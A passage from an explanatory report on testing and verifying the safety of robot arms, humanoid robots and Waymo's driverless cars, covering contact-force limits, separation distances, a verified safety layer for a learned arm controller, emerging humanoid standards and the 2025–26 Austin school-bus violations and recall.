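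The pain limits are uncertain. The volunteers in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* began to feel pain below the specification's limits but could bear more than those limits allow. Very few of those who reached the most they could bear had even minor bruising. This suggests that contact within the limits may hurt some people but is unlikely to injure a healthy adult. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* notes that most studies have tested only pinching or clamping, and supports the rule that people tolerate about twice as much force in an impact as when pinched or clamped. Its trial covered only two places on the body and two contact surfaces.

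### Measuring a collision

The speed formula is only a starting point. According to *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, approving a workplace that relies on force limiting requires measurements with a device that compresses like the human body. A typical device has a spring-mounted plate with a soft pad on top and sensors for force and pressure. The one in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) had a spring and pad chosen to imitate the back of the hand, and recorded the force 1,000 times a second.

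Engineers put a measuring device where the arm could hit or trap someone, then run the robot, with its real tool and program, into the device. They compare the readings with the limits for the body part at risk. ISO/PAS 5672, a test specification from ISO (2023), has separate methods for crushing and for impact. In an impact test, the device can move when struck, as a free hand would. If it is fixed in place, it registers a higher force, so engineers have to convert the result.

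Before that specification, engineers had little guidance on how to set up the test. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* notes that ISO/TS 15066 gave typical stiffnesses for parts of the body but no precise measurement instructions, so testers could interpret it differently.

A single force reading below the limit is weak evidence that an installation is safe, because repeated tests with the same device can vary widely. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 tests in which an arm hit a measuring device at 400 mm/s. The force averaged 98 N, below the 140 N limit for sustained contact, but the spread was ±44 N. If that is a standard deviation and the readings followed a bell curve, about one in six exceeded the limit. The device's certified error is only 3 N, and the paper attributes the variation to where the arm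 struck the device and when the stop command took effect.

### Keeping a distance

The other main safeguard, speed and separation monitoring, is meant to stop the arm before anyone can reach it. Laser scanners, light curtains or cameras measure the gap between the person and the arm, which must never fall below

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed and *v*ᵣ the robot's. *T*ᵣ is the reaction time, from the person's arrival to the start of braking, and *T*ₛ is the time the arm then takes to stop. *B* is the distance the arm covers while braking. *C* allows for errors in measuring positions and for how far someone can reach in before the sensor responds. Part 2's annex on this distance is mandatory, but its annex on contact limits is only informative.

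Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop at a constant deceleration, and *C* is 0.3 metres.

| Distance needed for | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| The person's approach | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
| The arm's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| The arm's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
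| Intrusion and uncertainty | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | about 1.2 m | about 2.2 m |

A camera-based detector that processes ten frames a second would cause the longer delay if it missed the person in four frames in a row. If the engineers had set the distance at 1.2 metres, the person and the arm could meet after 0.46 seconds, before the arm had begun to brake. The formula therefore has to use the longest credible reaction time. Engineers can't work out that time from a detector's average accuracy, because misses tend to come in consecutive frames.

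Slowing the arm lets people work closer to it. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the same braking, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s needs only about 0.6 metres of separation. Farrell and colleagues describe a run-time monitor that checks the distance for a robot hanging from an overhead gantry, although the warehouse was simulated.

### A learned controller with a trusted backup

A conventional arm repeats a path that engineers can inspect in advance. An arm controlled by a neural network may choose a different path each time, so testing a sample of its movements does not show that the next one will be safe. One solution is to let the network propose movements and have a simpler, verified program overrule it when necessary. Software engineers call this the Simplex architecture, which comes from work by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues in the 1990s. The network does the job well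 most of the time, and the safety argument depends on the simpler program and the rule for switching to it.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied this idea to an arm with six joints. A network trained by reinforcement learning chooses a new target position for the joints five times a second. Between those choices, a safety layer repeats the following check every 4 milliseconds:

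1. It takes the next short step of the movement the network has asked for and adds a braking movement that ends in a full stop.
2. It calculates all the space the arm could sweep through before it stops, and all the space the person could reach in that time.
3. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it follows the last braking movement that passed the check.

The proof works by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if a safe stop will be available afterwards. Whatever the network outputs, the arm can therefore fall back on a stop it has already checked. Thumm and Althoff's arm keeps moving only while its software can rule out a collision, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe kept going unless its software predicted one, so a wrong prediction left it moving.

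To keep this from making the arm too restricted to be useful, the safety layer brakes the arm five times as hard as it accelerates in normal work. A joint at its top speed can then stop in about 0.23 seconds. The layer assumes that no part of a person moves faster than 2 m/s, so it must allow for about 45 cm of human movement in that time.

Thumm and Althoff compared networks trained with and without the layer in two simulated tasks. The simulated person walked up to the arm's table and used a wrench, following a motion-capture recording of a real person. In the first task, the arm had to reach random positions. It hit the person while moving in about 20 per cent of attempts without the layer, and never with it. Both versions reached their target about 65 per cent of the time. In about 10 per cent of attempts, the person walked into the arm with the layer after it had stopped, which the researchers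 count as a safe collision.

In the second task, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unprotected network still drove the arm into the person in about a quarter of attempts late in training, and it never learned to reach the target. The protected network learned to move the arm around the person. Each collision ended the attempt, so preventing collisions gave the network more chance to learn the rest of the task.

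The simulation had no dangerous collisions, which is good evidence that the program works when its assumptions hold, but it barely tested those assumptions. It used a single recording of a person, with small changes in starting time and position, and the person did not react to the arm. A person who trips may throw out a hand faster than the assumed 2 m/s. The proof also requires sensors, such as a motion-capture system, that locate every joint of the body within a known error, and an arm that follows its planned path exactly. Thumm and Althoff cite a method that allows for errors in following the path. If a learned camera detector replaced the motion capture, engineers would need to know how often it fails and for how long, as with the taxiing aircraft.

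A follow-up, *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), extends the layer to other robots, as long as each can always reach a state where it will stay safe. An arm fixed to a table has such a state, but a robot that falls over when it loses power may not.

### One handover tested three ways

Proofs, simulations and physical trials each depend on assumptions that the other two can check. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) used all three on a robot that hands table legs to a person once its sensors detect that the person's gaze, hand position and pull are right. They first asked how often the handover would succeed. They estimated that a factory might need a success rate of 95 per cent, while 60 per cent would be enough for research.

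| | Formal model | Simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 100.0% | 80% | 88% |
| After corrections | 88.0% | 87.8% | No change |

The formal model was probabilistic, like the model of the taxiing aircraft. With no data on the sensors, the researchers guessed that each was right 95 per cent of the time. The simulation ran the robot's real control software, and the handover failed in 20 of 100 runs, mainly because the robot dropped the table leg, which the formal model had not allowed for. But when the real robot picked up and carried the leg 100 times, it dropped it only three times. The simulated robot dropped the leg too often because some of the simulator's physical settings, such as the properties of materials, were placeholders.

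Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each. Of the 12 failures, two were dropped legs, seven came from the pressure sensor and three from the system that tracked the person's hand. The pressure-sensor failures occurred when people pulled more gently than usual.

Even with these measured error rates, the formal model still predicted almost 100 per cent success, which did not match the trials. The model let the robot take new readings for up to 100 seconds and treated each one as an independent chance to get the right answer, but the error rates had been measured over whole handovers. Someone who pulls too gently for the sensor may well keep doing so, and then more readings do not help. When the researchers allowed each sensor only one result per handover, the predicted success rate fell to 90 per cent (0.929 × 0.969). Including dropped legs reduced it to 88 per cent.

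The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted both models to match the trials. New trials would have been a fairer test. The disagreements were more informative, since each led the researchers to a specific mistake. The corrected simulation also exposed a fault that neither of the other methods had found. In one of 500 runs, the control software crashed because its motion planner did not respond in time.

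The trials covered only favourable conditions. Eight of the ten volunteers worked or studied in robotics, and all had practised until they succeeded three times in a row. Even under these conditions, the success rate has a 95 per cent interval of about 80 to 94 per cent, so the robot was probably not good enough for the factory.

Webster and colleagues also checked other requirements, without trying to bring the methods into agreement:

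| Requirement | Formal model | Simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the leg if the person is ready | Met with 88% probability | Passed 446 of 446 | Failed 10 of 98 |
| Do not release it if the person is not ready | Always met | Passed 53 of 53 | Never tested |
| Start at restricted speed | Not modelled | Failed 63 of 500 | Failed 20 of 98 |
| Stay below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never tested | Passed 90 of 90 |

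The perfect simulation score in the first row came from a badly worded check. It counted the person as ready only when the sensors reported "ready", so a sensor that wrongly reported "not ready" could never cause a failure. The physical trials could not test the second requirement because the volunteers were always ready.

The speed requirements matter most for preventing injuries, but the formal model could not represent speed or distance. In both the simulation and the trials, the robot sometimes moved too fast as it returned to its starting position. The simulated person and robot never came within 10 cm of each other, so 500 runs without a violation of the last requirement gave no evidence about how fast the hand would move near a person.

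## Humanoid robots among people

Most safeguards for a robot arm rely on being able to stop it. A humanoid robot that walks on two legs needs power to stay upright, so switching off its motors can make it fall on someone nearby. Because it moves around, engineers can't measure people's distance from one fixed spot. Its makers also sell it as able to learn new jobs. The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (2025) includes this versatility in its definition, which requires a humanoid to be able to do widely varied tasks designed for people.

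### Falling as a hazard

The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Nearly all have a hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. If such a robot toppled like a uniform pole, its head would reach the floor at

*v* = √(3*gh*) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s

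where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* the robot's height. The fall would release about 530 joules and, starting from a lean of 5 degrees, take about 1.2 seconds. A real robot folds at the knees and hips, so these are rough figures. But an industrial arm that could pin someone's hand against a fixture may have to move at 0.3 m/s or less.

A humanoid robot that brakes its joints in the middle of a step will usually tip over. Prather and Keller rank the possible responses to an emergency stop or a power failure from worst to best. The crudest is to cut the power at once. The next is to brake the joints, and the one after that is to curl up to cover dangerous edges. At the level above, the robot checks its surroundings and chooses the safest way down, ideally with enough reserve power in its joints to finish the movement. At the highest level, the robot always moves so that a sudden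 collapse would miss anyone nearby.

In most of these designs, an emergency stop sets off a new movement, which has to work even if a fault in the sensors, computers or motors caused the emergency. The movement can also create a hazard. A robot that sits down to avoid a collision might sit on someone kneeling behind it, much as a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman during a safety manoeuvre.

Because the robot might fall, it must also keep farther from people. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, stretched in the direction it is moving. Suppose the robot needs 1.5 seconds to settle into a stable crouch. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 metres in that time, and the robot could fall across another 1.6 metres, so it has to react when the person is at least 4 metres away. This distance excludes the robot's own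 travel and any delay in detecting the person. The fixed arm in the earlier example needed about 1.2 metres.

Engineers usually rate a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. Prather and Keller argue that this measure suits failures such as worn-out relays better than loss of balance, since a robot can fall with every part working if the floor is slippery or someone bumps into it hard enough. They recommend borrowing from the car industry, where the standard ISO 21448 already covers hazards that arise without a fault.

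### ISO 25785-1 in late 2026

None of the older standards fits these robots. According to the proposal for a new one, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves about, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. Prather and Keller found one partial exception, the US standard R15.08 for industrial mobile robots, which does not rule out legs. But its stability check covers only loads that are too heavy or too far from the base. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists a 2026 reaffirmation of the part containing that check and a new part on users' duties.

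The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They include two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots. The standard applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it leaves out shops and homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Part 1 covers only the robot itself. A second part, on integrating the robot into a workplace, is still to come. For robot arms, integration is the stage at which engineers validate the finished application.

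Part 1 is still a committee draft under consultation and faces further rounds of comment and voting. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by a supplier with a seat on the working group, says the work began in July 2025 and is due to take three years, which suggests it will finish in mid-2028. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from 20 January 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a buyers' guide. None of the five ISO texts that the guide examined for humanoids and legged robots had been published when the guide was written, though the revised ISO 13482 was in final approval. Manufacturers will therefore have to show that their robots meet the law without a standard that describes how to do so.

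China is moving faster, at least in the number of standards. Its market regulator has approved six national standards for humanoids, including one on how they perceive their surroundings (Gasgoo, *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots*, 2026). A draft plan from the industry ministry proposes at least 100 standards by 2028, on subjects including capability testing and safety governance (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

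### Tests of the whole robot

ISO's published scope for Part 1 covers all significant hazards when people use the robot as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways, but it names no particular test and no pass mark. The most detailed public proposals come from Prather and Keller:

| Test | What the robot does | What testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | Stands on flat, sloping and uneven surfaces while pushed or pulled | Largest push survived, sway, recovery time |
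| Walking | Crosses varied ground and obstacles | Stumbles and falls, variation in steps |
| Load carrying | Moves loads of different weights, sizes and balance | Falls with a load, margin of stability |
| Fall recovery | Falls, or nearly falls, after a deliberate disturbance | Impact force, final pose, success rate |
| Human interaction | Hands something over or guides a person | Contact force, margin of stability |

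These are suggestions for standards that committees have not yet written. ASTM International (2023), a standards organisation, had already proposed a test of how well legged robots withstand disturbances, but two years later Prather and Keller found no published standard test method specifically for humanoids.

They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that a humanoid which does well in such tests will do well in real work. One reason is that twenty tasks, ten kinds of load and five floor surfaces already make 1,000 combinations to test. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the robot falls in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts takes 59 attempts without a fall, so testing every combination would take 59,000. Even that threshold is too lenient, because a robot that fell once in twenty attempts would be useless. Retraining the robot's software could also make the results out of date.

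An integrator who installs a fixed arm can measure its contact forces with the real tool and program, then sign off the application. A similar sign-off for a humanoid would no longer hold once the robot picked up a different tool or walked to another part of the building. Le Fil Robotique's summary advises buyers to define where the robot will work, what it will do and with whom before they talk to a manufacturer, because the same machine may fall under different standards on a production line and in a service role. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the flexibility that makes a humanoid worth buying. The alternative is to set and verify limits that apply to every task, such as a safe distance from people.

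### How Agility's Digit stops

Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, carries bins and parts in warehouses and factories. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over when communication with the controller failed, so the safeguard had created a new hazard at its interface with the robot.

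Agility then added an onboard safety controller to step in if the main software failed or made a bad decision, and a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a controlled halt. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller is rated level d, the level most industrial arms must reach. The company still judged these measures insufficient to protect people and kept every deployed robot behind barriers. An accredited laboratory inspected Digit at a customer's site in November 2025, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, but all the robots were still in enclosures or separate zones, so the inspection is not evidence that they can share a floor with people.

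Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. It uses cameras and other sensors to look for people, and when it finds one it moves away, stands still or sits down. NVIDIA supplies the computer and safety software that Agility is building into the detection system. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

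The video shows that the robot can detect someone and get down in time in at least one staged encounter. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an Agility interviewee made a much broader claim about working safely near people, saying "we have solved it". Judging that claim requires knowing how often the detector misses a person, how often the robot falls while getting down, and how close people were when it reacted. Neither the company's account nor Claims Journal's launch report, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), gives these figures.

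Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. Earlier Digits worked behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how the robot behaves when someone walks up to it. They are also too few to confirm level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. By the zero-failure formula used for robotaxis, 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure would show only that the rate is below about one in 22,000 hours. Engineers normally calculate the rate from the design and the reliability of its parts.

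Counting encounters would be more informative. An Agility executive spoke of warehouses with 150 robots. If each robot meets a person 100 times a shift and fails to detect the person in one of every 10,000 encounters, the warehouse will have one or two misses every shift. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 varied encounters without a miss, including people who are crouching, carrying boxes or half hidden by shelves. Agility says that AI safety performance must be quantifiable and that makers must keep monitoring it after deployment, and it is helping to write a technical specification on using AI in safety functions. It told the Senate that the industry owed the public "a solid safety argument backed by data", but the safety argument for Digit 5 lacks that data.

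The Norwegian-founded company 1X relies more on the robot's body for safety. Its home robot, NEO, has a soft covering and weighs about 30 kg, so its fall would release less than half as much energy as the average humanoid's fall. This protection works even when the software fails to detect a person. But a soft robot can still knock a child over or spill boiling water. Prather and Keller also warn that nobody yet knows how to apply the contact limits written for fixed arms to a humanoid.

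### What is publicly known about failures

Robotaxi operators in the US must report crashes to a federal regulator. Humanoid robot failures mostly become public through videos, company statements and lawsuits, which cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court in November 2025, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. He says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure gutted a safety plan after presenting it to investors who then funded the company. Figure said that it had fired him for poor performance, and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

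These claims come from one side of an employment dispute, and a general denial does not settle them. The skull claim is less significant than it sounds, because many industrial arms are strong enough to do the same. It matters more whether anything reliably prevents the robot from using that strength near a person. Records of the company's impact tests and the successive versions of its safety plan would be much better evidence than either side's public statements.

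In a milder incident in 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a frame began to thrash. Its owner, Cix Liv, who runs a robot-fighting company, said his team had started a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. The program normally balances the robot by pushing its feet against the floor. With no floor to push against, its corrections probably had no useful effect, so it kept making larger ones. The motors and the program may both have been working as designed, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem.

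Agility argues that makers whose robots bump into or strike people in public demonstrations have not prioritised safety. Agility competes with those makers, but a demonstration in a crowd is a poor place to find out how a robot behaves around people.

### What 50 successes prove

Many new humanoids run a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Researchers usually evaluate a policy by setting out objects, letting the robot attempt a task, recording success or failure, and resetting the scene by hand. This is slow, so many papers report only 10 or 20 trials per task.

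Suppose that a robot succeeds in all 50 of its trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the trials leave open at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of about 6 per cent, or 29 failures in a day of 500 attempts.

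| Trials, all successful | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Comparing two policies also takes many trials. If one succeeds in 45 of 50 trials and the other in 40, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their success rates are roughly 78 to 97 per cent and 66 to 90 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true difference between success rates of 90 and 80 per cent takes about 200 trials of each policy.

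For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), researchers at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real trials per task for each policy, about 1,800 in total. They ran the trials in random order, and the people running them did not know which policy was controlling the robot. The researchers warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

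Another weakness of a laboratory's own trials is that the policy may have learned to rely on features of that particular room. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025), evaluators at seven institutions chose their own scenes and tasks, ran two policies on each without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. More than 600 such comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies. The variety makes the ranking more credible than one from a single laboratory, but even the top-ranked policy may be unsafe. Both projects also used arms on fixed or table-like bases, so the robots could not fall over.

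### Knowing what is dangerous

A robot can hurt someone by correctly following a dangerous instruction, for example if it leaves a pan of hot oil within a toddler's reach. Researchers call the ability to recognise such hazards semantic safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes ASIMOV, a test of this ability built by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They used real images and hospital injury reports to generate situations, then asked AI models whether particular actions were undesirable. A model given the best set of written rules in its instructions agreed with human judgements 84.3 per cent of the time.

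Hazards come up more often in the questions than in ordinary work, so this result does not mean the robot would do something dangerous 16 per cent of the time. A right answer also does not ensure a safe movement, because ASIMOV is in effect an open-loop test. The network that moves the arms may be different from the one that answers the questions, and may not detect the toddler at all.

Trials of physical tasks leave out bystanders more completely. Researchers normally keep people clear of the robot, and someone stands by with a stop button, so even 1,800 trials may include no unplanned encounter with a person. Researchers also score the robot on whether it finished the job. In Thumm and Althoff's first simulated task, comparing success rates would have shown no difference between the arms with and without the safety layer, although only the arm without it hit the person while moving.

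## Austin, 2025–2026: school buses passed before and after a recall

During the 2025–26 school year, driverless Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped for children. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a bus that is showing its stop signals. These flashing red lights and swing-out stop arms protect children who may step out from behind the bus. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 and filed a recall in December, but the violations continued. Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, so the problem did not show up in its crash record, which is far better than that of human drivers.

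### How an update created the fault

The first public report came from an Atlanta television station, which aired video in September 2025 of a Waymo driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The federal regulator NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. This feature had not made cars drive past stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved the car on. The first event Waymo knows of was on 22 September,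 when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out.

Both the prediction method and the rule about priority vehicles had a sensible purpose, and each could have passed its own tests. The fault came from how they interacted, as in the component interaction accidents Leveson describes.

Waymo argued in the filing that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But a bus can hide a child until it is too late to brake. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district said in a letter that one car had passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

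### The fix, the recall and the parking lot

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee approved a correction outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The filing says this followed "successful validation" but does not describe the tests.

According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's lawyer wrote to Waymo on 20 November that five violations had occurred since 5 November, when the company said the updates were in place. Some of the cars may not have received the updates yet, which makes these violations weaker evidence against the fix. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee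 that they would obey the law.

Waymo refused. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems, but all of them already had the update, so the recall did not change how the cars drove.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that "another two or three violations" followed. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a further violation on 25 March became part of a federal investigation.

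### A wrong answer from Michigan

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, describes one violation in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, a four-lane road with no central barrier, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

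The Waymo's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan. Remote assistance agents give driverless vehicles information or advice from a distance. Another human driver passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

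School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings in its headline. The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB's account is preliminary and includes neither a probable cause nor a description of what the agent could see. A strobing light is dark for part of each cycle, so a bus with active signals might look inactive in a still image or a poor video feed.

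The design also allowed a car that had correctly stopped to drive on after one agent's mistaken answer. Waymo could have required a second agent to agree, or kept the car still until the bus's stop arms folded in. Either safeguard would have the small drawback of sometimes making a car wait longer than necessary, for example beside a broken-down bus.

The NTSB's account does not mention the rule about priority vehicles that Waymo had corrected in November, so the correction could have worked as intended without preventing this violation. Hafezizadeh also said that some Waymos had not stopped at all before approaching a bus, which suggests more than one fault. If so, repairing one would reduce violations without ending them.

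### Why the counts differ

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the recall had solved the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will examine the causes of those incidents and has not yet found that the fix was inadequate.

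The published counts cover different periods and different kinds of event:

| Count | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo | Citations linked to the software fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 19 | Austin school district | Violations reported in its November 2025 letter |
| 20 | Austin school district | Violations, as published on 6 January 2026 |
| 24 | Austin school district | Violations up to mid-January 2026 |
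| 6 | Atlanta public schools | Violations |

The count of 20 comes from Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). News reports in November 2026 still gave 19 for Austin, although the district had raised its count ten months earlier. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin in its summary but keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

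Austin's published figures do not show that most violations came after the fix. Adding the March violation to the 24 gives 25. At most 11 of these could have happened after 17 November, and that count includes all five in the lawyer's letter. NHTSA must therefore have used incidents that these figures leave out, perhaps from Waymo's own records or from other cities.

Human drivers commit most of the illegal passes of Austin's school buses. Cameras on all 519 of the district's buses now record a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district began using the current system in 2024. If violations are spread evenly over the school year, Waymo's cars committed less than 1 per cent of them up to mid-January. But Waymo's cars may also make up less than 1 per cent of the traffic, so their small share of violations does not show that they are better at stopping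 for buses. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered.

Human drivers also have to change their behaviour one at a time. Hafezizadeh attributes part of the fall in violations to fewer repeat offenders. Waymo can correct every car within days, so repeated violations after an update are a sign that the update was incomplete.

### Testing a repair before release

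To test a repair, engineers first need to reproduce the failure. They run the old software through a recorded or staged encounter until it drives past the bus, then run the new software through the same encounter. If the old software also handles the encounter correctly, the new software's success does not show that the repair worked.

This makes the parking-lot session hard to interpret. Using seven buses from different manufacturers was a good way to check whether the cars recognised different lights and stop arms. But the fault Waymo had described was that the software wrongly classified a car as blocking a priority vehicle, and that error may depend on traffic and road layout that a parking lot lacks.

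The session was also short, at four hours. If each car approached a bus every five minutes, there would be 96 approaches. If the unrepaired software failed on one approach in 80, it would still complete all 96 without a failure about 30 per cent of the time.

The next step is regression testing, in which engineers rerun situations that earlier software handled correctly to check that the updated software still does. A regression test with a stopped school bus might have caught the August fault if it lasted long enough and included whatever caused the software to classify the car as being in the way. The November repair also needed regression tests. It stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for a school bus, so engineers would need to check that cars still make way for a fire engine when there is no school bus, and that they set off again once the bus folds in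 its stop arms.

Tests of the car alone leave out the remote agents, who are part of the system whenever their answers can make a car move. Suppose the software asks for help in one bus encounter in ten, and agents wrongly answer "No" once in 100 questions. The fleet will then pass a bus illegally in one encounter in 1,000, even if the software never makes a mistake. Waymo could measure the agents' error rate by mixing recorded bus encounters with known answers into the agents' normal work, at the usual image quality and time pressure. Testing the agents without the software would not be enough, because their error rate also depends on the wording of the software's question and what the software shows them.

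### How many clean weeks are enough

Even a thorough set of tests can miss a cause that nobody has thought of, so a repair also has to be confirmed in service. The Austin district's 24 violations came in about 19 weeks of school, or roughly 1.25 a week. If they occur independently, the formula for failure-free driving gives the probability of three clean weeks at the old rate:

exp(−1.25 × 3) = exp(−3.75) ≈ 0.024

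Three clean weeks would therefore happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time if the repair had done nothing. That is good evidence of some improvement, but a repair that removed only some of the causes could easily produce the same result:

| True rate after the repair | Chance of three clean weeks | Clean weeks needed to rule out this rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 a week (no improvement) | 2% | 2.4 |
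| 0.625 a week (half as many) | 15% | 4.8 |
| 0.25 a week (a fifth as many) | 47% | 12 |
| One in a 36-week school year | 92% | 108 |

Only weeks when school buses are running count as evidence, so a Christmas holiday without violations adds nothing. Showing that violations happen less than once a school year would take three school years without a violation, and Waymo would update its software many times in that period.

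During the staged installation in November, some cars had the repair while others did not, but there were probably too few violations to compare the two groups. At 1.25 a week, all of Waymo's cars in Austin would have had only about two in those 12 days. Waymo could learn more by measuring violations per encounter with a school bus instead of per week. It found the September event through its own monitoring, so it can probably also identify the encounters in which its cars waited correctly.

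Waymo replied to the recall query that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this statement. There were about 20 weeks of school from late March to early November. At the old rate, Austin alone would have had about 25 violations in those weeks, and the probability of none would be less than one in a billion. If Waymo's statement is accurate and the police or the district cite most violations, its cars have clearly improved. Having no citations over that period would still be compatible with about five violations a school year in Austin.

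The statement covers only citations, though, and a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the September event. The improvement since March also does not show that the November repair was adequate, because later changes may have caused the improvement. Waymo was still working with the district on tests of stop-arm lighting in early 2026, according to School Bus Fleet.

### Closed freeways

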